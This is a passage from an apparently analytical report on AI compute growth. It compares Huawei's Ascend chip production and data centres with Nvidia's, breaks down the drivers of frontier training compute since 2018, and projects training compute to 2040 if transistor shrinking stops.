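| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 216 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 |

A study by Ben Cottier, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, puts Horinger's computing capacity in November 2026 at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre in August 2024, a Google site, was about as large as Horinger is now.

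The gap in power is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18% of that power but 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so it needs about 2.6 times as much power for the same computing capacity. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips would take about 2,400 megawatts.

This agrees closely with the 2.5-fold penalty for CloudMatrix, but it isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI used the efficiency of Ascend chips to convert power into computing capacity, so much of the agreement comes from the chips' specifications. The images do show the size of the site. At full load, a 2.6-fold penalty means about 105 of the 170 megawatts are wasted, or 0.9 terawatt-hours a year.

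The building that Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028 may be even less efficient. Huawei reportedly intends it for up to 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks will be full. It projects that the building will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 480 at the site today. Peak 8-bit speed understates the 950's performance, because it leaves out the chip's 4-bit circuits and faster memory.

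### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's totals for the same years are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. The 2026 estimate for Huawei consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Its total matches Huawei's target, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*.

These chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. Each 950 counts as half an H100 and each 910C as nearly 0.8, so the 910Cs account for almost two-fifths of Huawei's total. Their memory comes from a stockpile of foreign HBM and from smuggling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

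The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, is more pessimistic. It claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI finds a similar gap, nearly 200-fold in 2026, only when it excludes Ascends that use foreign-made HBM.

DeepSeek alone could use much of Huawei's supply. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports plans for a one-gigawatt site. At Horinger's current efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

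### How much of the gap is due to the process

The gap in total output between Nvidia and Huawei is a poor measure of the difference in their transistors. Counting only Ascends with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI divides the nearly 200-fold gap of 2026 into two factors. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing speed per gigabyte. On a log scale, memory supply accounts for about 81% of the gap. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to catch up enough to cut the memory factor to 11, while the speed factor rises to 9. Each would then account for about half of a 100-fold gap.

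In September 2025, when Huawei still had a stock of TSMC dies, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al.) already identified HBM as the bottleneck. Export controls cover both HBM and the tools for making advanced chips. If transistors stopped shrinking everywhere, Nvidia's suppliers could still make HBM, so the rest of the industry would not face this constraint.

The gap between individual chips is a better test, but the process explains only part of that too. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion FP4 operations per second and the 950 performs 2,000 trillion, a ratio of 6.75, which splits as

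6.75 = 2 (silicon area) × 2.25 (8-bit speed per mm²) × 1.5 (extra gain from FP4).

Area accounts for 36% of the gap, speed per square millimetre for 42% and the stronger 4-bit circuits for 21%. Transistor density directly affects only the second factor, which also depends on clock speed, power and circuit design. But SMIC's yields probably led Huawei to choose small dies, so some of the area gap also reflects the process. With the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. The smaller dies give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but a chip with two of them has only about 60% of the silicon, and so about 60% of the speed, of a chip with two larger dies. A manufacturer that had perfected its previous process would have much less reason to choose smaller dies.

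Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in FP4 performance per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold as Nvidia moves from Blackwell to Rubin. Rubin's 1.62 times higher transistor density accounts for about half of that increase on a log scale, and wider matrix circuits and a faster clock account for most of the rest.

The 950DT's lower price narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers, per dollar, 3.4 times as much FP4 speed, 2.25 times as much FP8 speed and the same memory bandwidth. Both prices are uncertain, and Nvidia's includes a much larger profit margin than a company competing hard for customers could charge.

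Software widens the gap between Ascend and Nvidia chips beyond what their specifications show. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't get a run to finish. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the Chinese software bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A shortage of dense transistors doesn't cause these problems, and Nvidia would keep its software advantage even if transistors stopped shrinking.

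These differences mostly make Huawei's position worse than that of an industry that ran out of smaller transistors, but two others make it better. Huawei built its best-selling chips from TSMC dies and Korean memory, which a company limited to Chinese suppliers could not have done. It also knew from Nvidia's example that matrix circuits, short number formats and paired dies would help, whereas a leading company with no denser process ahead of it would have to find the next such improvement itself.

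## Frontier training runs since 2018: more chips, longer runs, better chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The developers of the largest AI models have also bought more chips each year, but their chips got faster and their training runs got longer. Epoch AI has estimated how much each of these three trends contributed to the growth of training compute. Combining those estimates with the Nvidia figures for process gains gives a rough estimate of how much of that growth came from smaller transistors.

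### Splitting the growth three ways

Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. It excludes models published before 2018 and models made by further training an existing one, which leaves 63. For each model, it uses the number of chips, the length of the training run and the chip's peak speed, where known. If the developer didn't report the number format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit matrix arithmetic on any chip that supports it.

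It then fits a constant yearly growth rate to each of the three quantities. To see how much the rates depend on which models are in the data, it draws 500 random samples from the same models, with repeats allowed, and refits the rates to each one. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of those rates.

| | Growth per year | Range | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
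| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | – | 100% (rounded) |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | – |

The product of the three rates is lower than the directly measured growth because developers publish different details for different models, so each rate comes from a different subset of models. For models where Epoch AI knew all three quantities, their product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×.

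Treating the shortfall as a fourth factor instead gives it 9% of the growth and lowers the shares for chip count, run length and chip speed to 37%, 30% and 24%. Better utilization could explain most of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that utilization gains would account for 7% of the growth if included, with a range of 0% to 12%.

Speed per chip has the narrowest range of the three factors. Even if all three estimates were wrong in the least favourable direction, its share of the growth would stay between about 21% and 35%. The split between more chips and longer runs is less certain. When Epoch AI looked only at the top five models at each date, the share from more chips rose from 40% to 48%.

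Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in speed per chip from 1.4× to 1.6× a year, probably because it captures more of the move to matrix circuits. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, was six times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as its predecessor. Speed rises in steps as developers adopt each new generation of chips, so a smooth curve may not fit well. Epoch AI tried a stepped curve and found no significant difference in the yearly rate.

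The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models and years are included. Epoch AI estimates 4.2× a year since 2018, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3× a year. For the largest language models, growth since 2020 has been about 5× a year.

Comparing two well-known models gives a rough check on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and lists Grok 4 (July 2025) as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a 1,700-fold increase in a little over five years, or about 4.3× a year.

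### What smaller transistors contributed

Speed per chip has grown through denser processes, but also through other changes such as larger packages and matrix circuits. For Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, process improvements contributed 3× between 2012 and 2024 if measured by energy per operation, or about 10× if measured by transistor density. That is 1.10× or 1.21× a year. On a log scale, process improvements account for 7% or 15% of the growth in training compute, and 27% or 56% of the growth in speed per chip.

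At 4.17× a year, training compute would grow about 90,000-fold in eight years. Smaller transistors would account for a factor of 2.1 to 4.6 of that growth. Without that contribution, and with everything else the same, developers would have reached the same training compute six to thirteen months later.

That estimate's weakest assumption is that the rate of progress of one company's chips since 2012 applies to all frontier runs since 2018. The period matters because the transistor density of Nvidia's chips didn't rise at a constant rate. It rose fivefold between the V100 of 2017 and the B200 of 2024, or 1.26× a year, which would raise the upper share from 15% to 18%. Dally's slides don't give an energy factor for those years, so the lower share can't be updated in the same way.

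The choice of company is less of a problem. Google trained many of the frontier models on its own TPUs, but Sun and colleagues found that transistor density depends mostly on the manufacturer, and Google uses the same small group of manufacturers. Developers also use chips that are several years old, but a constant delay doesn't change the yearly growth rate.

The process share depends only on the yearly gain from the process and the yearly growth of training compute, not on how the remaining growth is divided between chip count, run length and chip design. The next table therefore varies those two rates.

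| Growth of training compute per year | Basis | Share if process gives 1.10× | Share if process gives 1.21× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | Frontier models since 2018, with AlphaGo | 8% | 16% |
| 3.65× | Product of the three trends | 7% | 15% |
| 4.17× | Frontier models since 2018, measured directly | 6% | 13% |
| 5× | Largest language models since 2020 | 6% | 12% |

Epoch AI finds that the raw speed of AI chips, excluding gains from matrix circuits and shorter number formats, rose around 20% a year, almost the same as the 21% from density. This independent estimate supports the higher rate only loosely, because raw speed also reflects larger dies and faster clocks.

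### The same growth counted in dollars

Splitting the number of chips into spending and price shows how much of the growth was simply money.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI clusters from 2019 to early 2025. It fits trends to 57 of them, each among the ten fastest in the world when it started operating. The 16-bit speed of these leading clusters grew 2.5× a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9× a year after inflation, so a dollar bought about 1.32× as much speed as the year before. Epoch AI's hardware database gives nearly the same growth in speed per dollar, 30% a year. The two figures agree partly because Pilz and colleagues estimated many of the costs from chip prices and used Epoch AI's hardware data.

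If the largest training runs used hardware that grew like these clusters, the 4.17-fold yearly growth splits as follows.

| Source | Growth per year | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 1.9× | 45% |
| Price-performance | 1.32× | 19% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 30% |
| Remainder | 1.09× | 6% |

The remainder is about as large as the trend in utilization, but it could equally come from differences between the clusters and the training runs.

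The cost of one run rises faster than the cost of the cluster, because a longer run uses up more of the cluster's working life. Estimates of the growth in run cost vary widely. Pilz and colleagues quote a rate of 2.4× a year from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which covers models published up to the end of 2023. Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8× a year. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has training costs rising 3.5× a year and the training compute of frontier language models rising 5×. At those rates, a dollar buys 1.43× as much training compute each year, and higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute on a log scale.

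These estimates cover different models and years, so the rise from 2.4× to 3.5× may not mean that spending accelerated. But in all of them, spending is the largest source of growth. The companies' accounts are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, though these figures include the cost of experiments and serving customers.

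### Why a new process helps price less than speed

The cost of a transistor is

cost per transistor = cost of a square millimetre of finished wafer ÷ transistors per square millimetre.

A new process raises transistor density, but it also makes each wafer more expensive, because printing finer patterns takes more steps and costlier machines. TSMC claims a density gain of a little over 1.15× for N2. If an N2 wafer costs over about 15% more than its predecessor, each transistor costs more too. In that case, a chip designer can still build a faster chip, because the same area holds more transistors, but the extra transistors don't increase speed per dollar.

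Some estimates suggest that cost per transistor stopped falling over a decade ago. According to Asterisk, figures from International Business Strategies show it reaching a low at 28 nm in 2011, then rising by 3 nm to a level last seen around 2005. This is one consultancy's estimate from 2023 or earlier, and it's hard to verify because manufacturers keep their wafer prices private.

More recent chip prices provide an indirect test, and the next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid for Nvidia's chips. The GB200 is a Blackwell GPU sold in racks. Its price is inferred from Epoch AI's finding that it was about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and delivered 1.76 times the performance per dollar in late 2025.

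| Chip | Process | Price | Transistors (billions) | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7 nm | $12,000 | 54 | $220 |
| H100, in 2023 | 4N | $30,000 | 80 | $375 |
| H100, in 2025 | 4N | $26,000 | 80 | $325 |
| GB200 | 4NP | about $37,000 | 208 | about $180 |

The price per transistor rose by about 70% when Nvidia moved to a much denser process, then fell by nearly half with a new chip on a refined version of the same process. This fits the view that denser processes don't make transistors cheaper, but can't prove it, because these prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, and the H100 came out just as demand for AI chips surged.

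Google's costs are more informative because Google designs its TPUs and pays a manufacturing partner to produce them. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $3,400 for each TPU v4 and $4,100 for each TPU v6e, a later chip with about 6.7 times the 8-bit speed. The chip cost per unit of 8-bit speed therefore fell to less than a fifth. If transistors had been getting steadily more expensive, better design would have had to account for more than the whole gain. That is possible, since Google has greatly improved its designs on an unchanged process before. Without transistor counts for both chips, we can't tell how much of the gain came from cheaper transistors.

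An Nvidia chip's price includes much more than the cost of manufacturing it. In late 2025, the TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at the price Google pays, while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

Cheaper transistors would also reduce only part of a chip's cost. Memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost, so halving the cost of everything else would lower the total by less than a fifth.

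Improvements in the manufacturing process explain less of the growth in training compute once chip prices are considered. Price-performance accounts for about 19% of that growth. If the process contributed the same fraction of price-performance as of speed per chip, between 27% and 56%, its share of the growth would be between 5% and 11%. If cost per transistor has stopped falling, its share could be close to zero, apart from savings on electricity.

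The manufacturing process matters more for a developer with plenty of money but limited electricity than it does when growth is measured in dollars. Pilz and colleagues find that the power needed by leading clusters doubled each year, while their 16-bit speed per watt rose 1.34× a year, almost entirely because of better chips. By Dally's energy measure, the process improved efficiency 1.10× a year, which accounts for 31% of that gain and 10% of the growth in the clusters' speed.

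### The leading clusters

Pilz and colleagues split the 2.5× annual growth in the performance of leading clusters into 1.6× from more chips and 1.6× from faster ones. Their figure for chip speed is higher than the 1.41× in Epoch AI's analysis of training runs, although both use peak speeds. The samples differ, since new clusters usually contain recent chips while new models may have been trained on older ones. Pilz and colleagues also compare their figure with the 1.38× annual growth in the 16-bit speed of AI chips generally, and think theirs is higher because leading clusters use the best chips available.

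The biggest machines at the start and end of the period show the same pattern. Summit, a US government supercomputer that led in 2019, had 27,648 V100s. Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of power.

57× (cluster speed) = 7.2 (number of chips) × 7.9 (speed per chip)

Transistor density rose 3.8-fold between the V100 and the H100, which is about a third of the 57-fold gain on a log scale. Density's share of the growth in training compute is much smaller, at 15%, partly because training compute also includes run length. The 57-fold comparison also starts from Summit, which was unusually large relative to the trend, so it understates how much developers gained by buying more chips.

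Company-owned clusters grew faster than government and university ones, at 2.7× a year compared with 1.9×. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take under two hours on Colossus.

The record has grown faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.5 million at Colossus 2.

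Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the computing power that the largest known training runs needed, assuming those runs reached 40% of peak speed. Developers share their clusters among many experiments and often use them to serve customers, so they could in principle speed up a single run by giving it a larger part of the cluster. The factor of ten is uncertain because the data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI clusters and about half of those used for the 25 largest runs.

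### New capacity worldwide

Individual clusters can grow faster than the world's total computing capacity for a while, because a developer can concentrate chips in one place, but in the long run their growth is limited by chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. It sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, for which the company had recorded no sales by July 2026.

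Epoch AI's quarterly data on spending and performance per dollar shows where the growth came from. Each row of the table compares the last quarter of a year with the same quarter a year earlier, except the first row, which covers only three quarters.

| Period | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1× | 1.0× | 4.0× |
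| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

The performance figures are each chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its number format, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's figure. They are based on estimated sales and one typical price per chip.

The 2023 surge came from higher spending, while performance per dollar hardly changed. The fourfold rise over three quarters equals about 6× a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. By 2025, better performance per dollar accounted for 57% of the growth on a log scale, mostly because Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Both belong to the same process generation, so the gain is weak evidence of what a new process would have added.

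Epoch AI estimates that price-performance in these units has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%. It also reports that a GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which works out to about the same yearly rate over nine years. Both rates are higher than the 30% a year in Epoch AI's hardware database. At 49% a year, price-performance would account for 28% of a 4.17-fold yearly growth in training compute instead of 19%, and spending would account for correspondingly less.

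OpenAI's fleet is the clearest example of a single developer's growth because OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity. According to Epoch AI, that capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Computing power grew 16.5-fold over the two years because electrical capacity grew about 9.5-fold and computing per watt grew 1.7-fold. On a log scale, the added electricity accounts for about 80% of the growth.

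OpenAI's computing power therefore grew faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of that year's total, so their share can still grow. Once they use most of the total, their computing power can't grow faster than the world's supply.

### How long a run can last

Longer runs provided about a third of the growth in training compute in Epoch AI's breakdown. Unlike spending or chip speed, run length soon reaches a limit. If a run would take too long, the developer does better to wait for faster hardware.

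Suppose a run would take two years on today's cluster, and clusters get 2.5 times as fast each year. A developer who waits a year can do the same work in 0.8 years and finish after 1.8 years, two months sooner. Waiting pays whenever the run would last longer than

1 ÷ ln(yearly growth in speed).

For growth of 2.5× a year, the limit on the length of a training run is about 1.1 years. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year, the combined growth would be 7.5× a year and the limit would fall to about six months. Competition shortens runs further, since a company can't sell a new model until it finishes training.

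Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical limit on training duration. It compares the training compute of 42 leading language models since 2020 with the compute their hardware could have delivered in a full year. Actual training compute grew 4.8× a year, while the compute possible in a one-year run grew 3.2× a year. If both trends continue, they meet in March 2029, when the largest runs would last a full year. Epoch AI gives two ranges for that date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036.

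If runs stopped getting longer at that point, and nothing made up for the lost growth, training compute would grow 3.2× a year instead of 4.8×. The 3.2× estimate is rough (the range is 2.3× to 4.3×) because Epoch AI knew both the compute and the run length for only 19 of the models. Allowing runs of up to three years would delay that point only until 2031.

Epoch AI also gives different estimates of how fast runs are lengthening, 1.4× a year here and 1.53× a year in its breakdown of frontier models since 2018. At 1.4×, longer runs would account for only 21% of the 4.8-fold growth in language models' training compute.

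Developers could make up for the loss by using more chips at once. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across multiple clusters. But the extra chips come from the same global supply, so developers would reach the limit of that supply sooner.

If training runs stopped getting longer, but the number of chips and their performance kept growing at their post-2018 rates, training compute would grow 2.4× a year. Smaller transistors, which contribute 1.10× to 1.21× a year, would account for 11% to 22% of that growth, compared with 7% to 15% when run length is also growing.

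## Training compute to 2040 if transistors stop shrinking

Training runs will probably reach their practical length limit around 2029, so growth in training compute in the 2030s has to come from more and faster chips. If transistors also stop shrinking, chips lose one source of speed gains. How much this reduces training compute by 2040 depends partly on when shrinking stops, but much more on how many chips developers can still afford.

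### When shrinking is likely to end

The semiconductor industry's joint forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), tracks ground rules, which are the smallest dimensions and spacings a manufacturing process allows. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) has these levelling off around 2028, and the 2022 edition kept that date. IRDS (2016) had put the end at about 2024, so the forecast date moved four years later between the 2016 and 2020 editions.

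Constantin's 2023 article in Asterisk explains two physical limits behind such dates. The energy needed to switch a transistor falls as the transistor shrinks. Once that energy is as small as the random fluctuations that heat produces, the transistor turns on and off by itself. For silicon, the article puts that point at a gate length of 4 to 5 nm and forecast that the industry would reach it by 2030. The second limit is that the light used to print circuits can't resolve features much smaller than half its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs IRDS, expected lithography to reach that limit around 2029.

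Neither limit stops chips from getting denser, because designers can still rearrange transistors of the same size. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the dimensions and year that Imec, a Belgian research centre, expects for each node. The last column shows the density implied by gate spacing and cell height.

| Node | Expected | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
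|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | current | 48 | 132 | 1.0× |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2× |

Density more than doubles between A10 and A3. From A14 to A3 it grows about 1.10× a year, compared with 1.21× a year for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2012. Even if the roadmap holds, density will grow at about half its old pace on a log scale.

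Much of the later gain depends on a new structure called the CFET (complementary field-effect transistor). Logic circuits need n-type and p-type transistors, which manufacturers now place side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, imec expects today's nanosheet transistors to work down to A10 and CFETs to take over "most likely from A7 onwards", extending the roadmap to at least A3. The article gives no years for these nodes. It says that at A7 manufacturers could instead push nanosheets to their limits, or split a chip into layers and make each one with the process that suits it best.

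CFETs have been delayed before. An earlier roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, had them arriving with A10 in 2028. They are now planned for one node and about five years later, and Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* puts A7 a year later still, in 2034. Planned dimensions have slipped too. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, an earlier imec presentation, had gate spacing falling to between 36 and 40 nm at A7. As a stopgap until CFETs are ready, imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* proposes the forksheet, a modified nanosheet transistor, to carry the industry to A10.

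CFETs are still a laboratory technology. In test devices that imec presented in 2026, 85% of the lower p-type transistors survived processing, up from 45% in earlier work. A GPU has hundreds of billions of transistors and can tolerate failures in only a tiny fraction of them. Density could therefore stop growing in the early 2030s, although imec doesn't expect that.

### Eight projections from 2032 to 2040

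The projection compounds two yearly growth rates over eight years:

growth in training compute = (growth in number of chips × growth in speed per chip)⁸

The projections keep run length and utilization fixed. The number of chips grows either 1.69× a year, as in frontier training runs since 2018, or 1.2× a year if spending slows. Speed per chip has grown 1.41× a year over the same period. Without better processes, it would grow 1.29× a year if they contributed 1.10× (Dally's measure, based on energy), or 1.16× if they contributed 1.21× (the measure based on density). A final case assumes that chips stop getting faster altogether. The results use unrounded rates.

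| | Speed per chip grows 1.41× a year | 1.29× | 1.16× | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 1.69× a year | 1,040× | 500× | 220× | 67× |
| Chips grow 1.2× a year | 67× | 32× | 14× | 4.3× |

Losing only the process gains reduces training compute in 2040 by a factor of 2.1 or 4.6. Slower growth in the number of chips reduces it by a factor of 15, about as much as if chips stopped getting faster altogether, so the table shows 67× for both cases.

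The next table shows how many years after 2040 training compute would reach 1,040 times its 2032 level if the same rates continued.

| | Speed per chip grows 1.41× a year | 1.29× | 1.16× | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 1.69× a year | 0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Chips grow 1.2× a year | 5.2 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 30 |

Losing the density gains causes a longer delay when everything else is growing slowly. A developer whose chip purchases grow 1.69× a year needs 2.3 more years to reach the target without those gains. If purchases grow only 1.2× a year, the target is already delayed by 5.2 years, and losing the density gains adds another 7.6. Smaller transistors therefore matter more when spending has levelled off than they have during the boom since 2018.

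Even the most optimistic result is far below the 90,000-fold growth that would occur if training compute kept growing for eight years at its rate since 2018. Assuming that training runs don't get longer reduces growth by a factor of 30, several times the reduction from losing the process gains.

The projection probably starts the loss too early, because AI chips reach a new process some years after it appears. TSMC began producing 3 nm chips in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's first data-centre GPU on that process, Rubin, followed about three years later. If A10 were the last denser process, AI chips would reach it around 2034. Only six of the eight years would then lack process gains, and the loss would be a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

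### What would have to replace shrinking

The 1.16× and 1.29× columns assume every other source of speed keeps growing at its old rate. Over eight years, 1.16× a year makes a chip 3.4 times as fast and 1.29× makes it 7.5 times as fast. Between the K20X and the B200, the silicon in each Nvidia package grew about 1.09× a year. At that rate, the silicon per package would double by 2040, and designers would have to get another 1.7× from other sources to reach 3.4×, or 3.7× to reach 7.5×.

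A design gain of 1.7× seems achievable. Google got more than that from one TPU to the next on the same process, and Nvidia has announced a package with twice Rubin's silicon. A 3.7× gain is much less certain. Nvidia's 16-bit speed per transistor has not improved since the H100 of 2022, and by the 2030s developers will probably have finished switching to shorter number formats.

Stacked transistors (CFETs) could also produce the higher figure. If density keeps growing 1.10× a year, as in imec's roadmap, and design and packaging add 1.16×, speed per chip grows about 1.28× a year. The 1.29× column therefore also roughly describes a world in which CFETs arrive on schedule and developers can use all the density they provide. Compared with that world, a failure of CFETs would reduce compute in 2040 by a factor of about 2.2, close to the low end of the range above. The 4.6× loss compares a world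 without denser processes to one in which density grows at its old rate, which imec no longer expects.

If design gains run out too, the "no growth" column applies. It also assumes that packages stay the same size, but this matters little because a developer who can afford more silicon can buy extra chips instead of larger packages.

### Money and factory capacity

Cost links the two growth rates, which the table treats as independent. A developer following the fast row would need 67 times as many chips in 2040 as in 2032. In the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calls a $140 billion training system in 2028 "borderline plausible". If the largest system of 2032 cost the same, and the price of a chip did not change, the system of 2040 would cost over $9 trillion. If the number of chips grew only 1.2× a year, it would cost about $600 billion.

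Manufacturing capacity makes the growth in the fast row even harder to achieve. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long each kind of expansion takes from plan to use, and how much one AI company would have to spend before that expansion became the main constraint.

| Expansion | Spending on compute | Time needed (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
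| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

If purchases grow 1.69× a year, demand for chips rises more than tenfold in the four and a half years it takes to build a new factory. A manufacturer would have to commit to a tenfold expansion before knowing whether customers would still want the chips. If purchases grow 1.2× a year, demand rises 2.3-fold over the same period, which is a much more ordinary expansion to commit to.

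A commenter on Nesov's post reached a similar growth rate from the supply side. He estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2025, so AI chips could expand once by taking capacity from other customers. After that, he expects the area of AI silicon to grow about 1.3× a year. If packages also keep growing 1.09× a year, the number of chips can grow only about 1.19× a year, almost the same rate as in the slow row. The fast row would need 135 times as much silicon in 2040 as in 2032.

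The slow row is therefore the better guide to the 2030s, unless AI earns enough to pay for a much larger chip industry. In that row, the eight-year gain falls from 67× to between 14× and 32× if transistors stop shrinking.

### Research spending

Research spending also links the two rates. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in the discussion with Nesov that chips have improved at a steady rate only because companies kept spending more on research. If total spending on chips levels off, research budgets level off too, and gains in chip efficiency could fall almost to zero.

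Nesov replied that he was using the historical rate as an anchor and wasn't confident it would continue. He added that chip research takes many years to pay off, so the boom of the 2020s could still be improving chips in the 2030s. Both points seem right, and a simple calculation can combine them.

Suppose chip speed depends on accumulated research, and research spending has grown as fast as the number of chips, at 1.69× a year. Speed growth of 1.41× a year then means that each doubling of accumulated research makes chips about 1.6 times as fast. If research spending grows only 1.2× a year from 2032, chips become 4.7 times as fast by 2040 instead of 16 times, and the 67× in the slow row falls to about 20× even if transistors keep shrinking. If spending stays flat, chips become only 2.9 times as fast.

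The calculation is crude, since AI chip sales fund only part of semiconductor research and phone makers also want better processes. Still, a spending slowdown makes slow chip improvement more likely, so the results at the lower right of the table are more probable than they would be if the two rates were independent.

### Ways to compensate

Some effects of an end to transistor shrinking would help AI developers. Today, a chip factory using the best process falls behind within a few years. If no better process arrives, the factory stays competitive, and its owner could add capacity with money that would otherwise go towards developing and equipping the next process.

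Old chips would keep their value for the same reason. A developer who buys the same number of chips every year and retires them after four years would have twice as many in use by keeping them for eight, if they last that long. This makes sense only if newer chips are not much faster or more efficient. The doubling happens only once, but it could make up for almost all of a 2.1× loss over eight years.

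Falling profit margins would bring another one-time gain. Nesov estimates that margins account for at most about 60% of the full cost of a training system. Eliminating a 60% margin would cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, which he equates to 2.8 years of progress at 1.4× a year. The real gain would be smaller, because chip designers need some profit to pay for research, and Google already avoids much of the margin by designing its own chips.

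### Electricity and heat

Without better energy efficiency, power demand grows as fast as computing speed. Computing speed per watt in the leading clusters has risen 1.34× a year. Removing the 1.10× a year from better manufacturing processes leaves 1.22× a year, or a fivefold gain in eight years.

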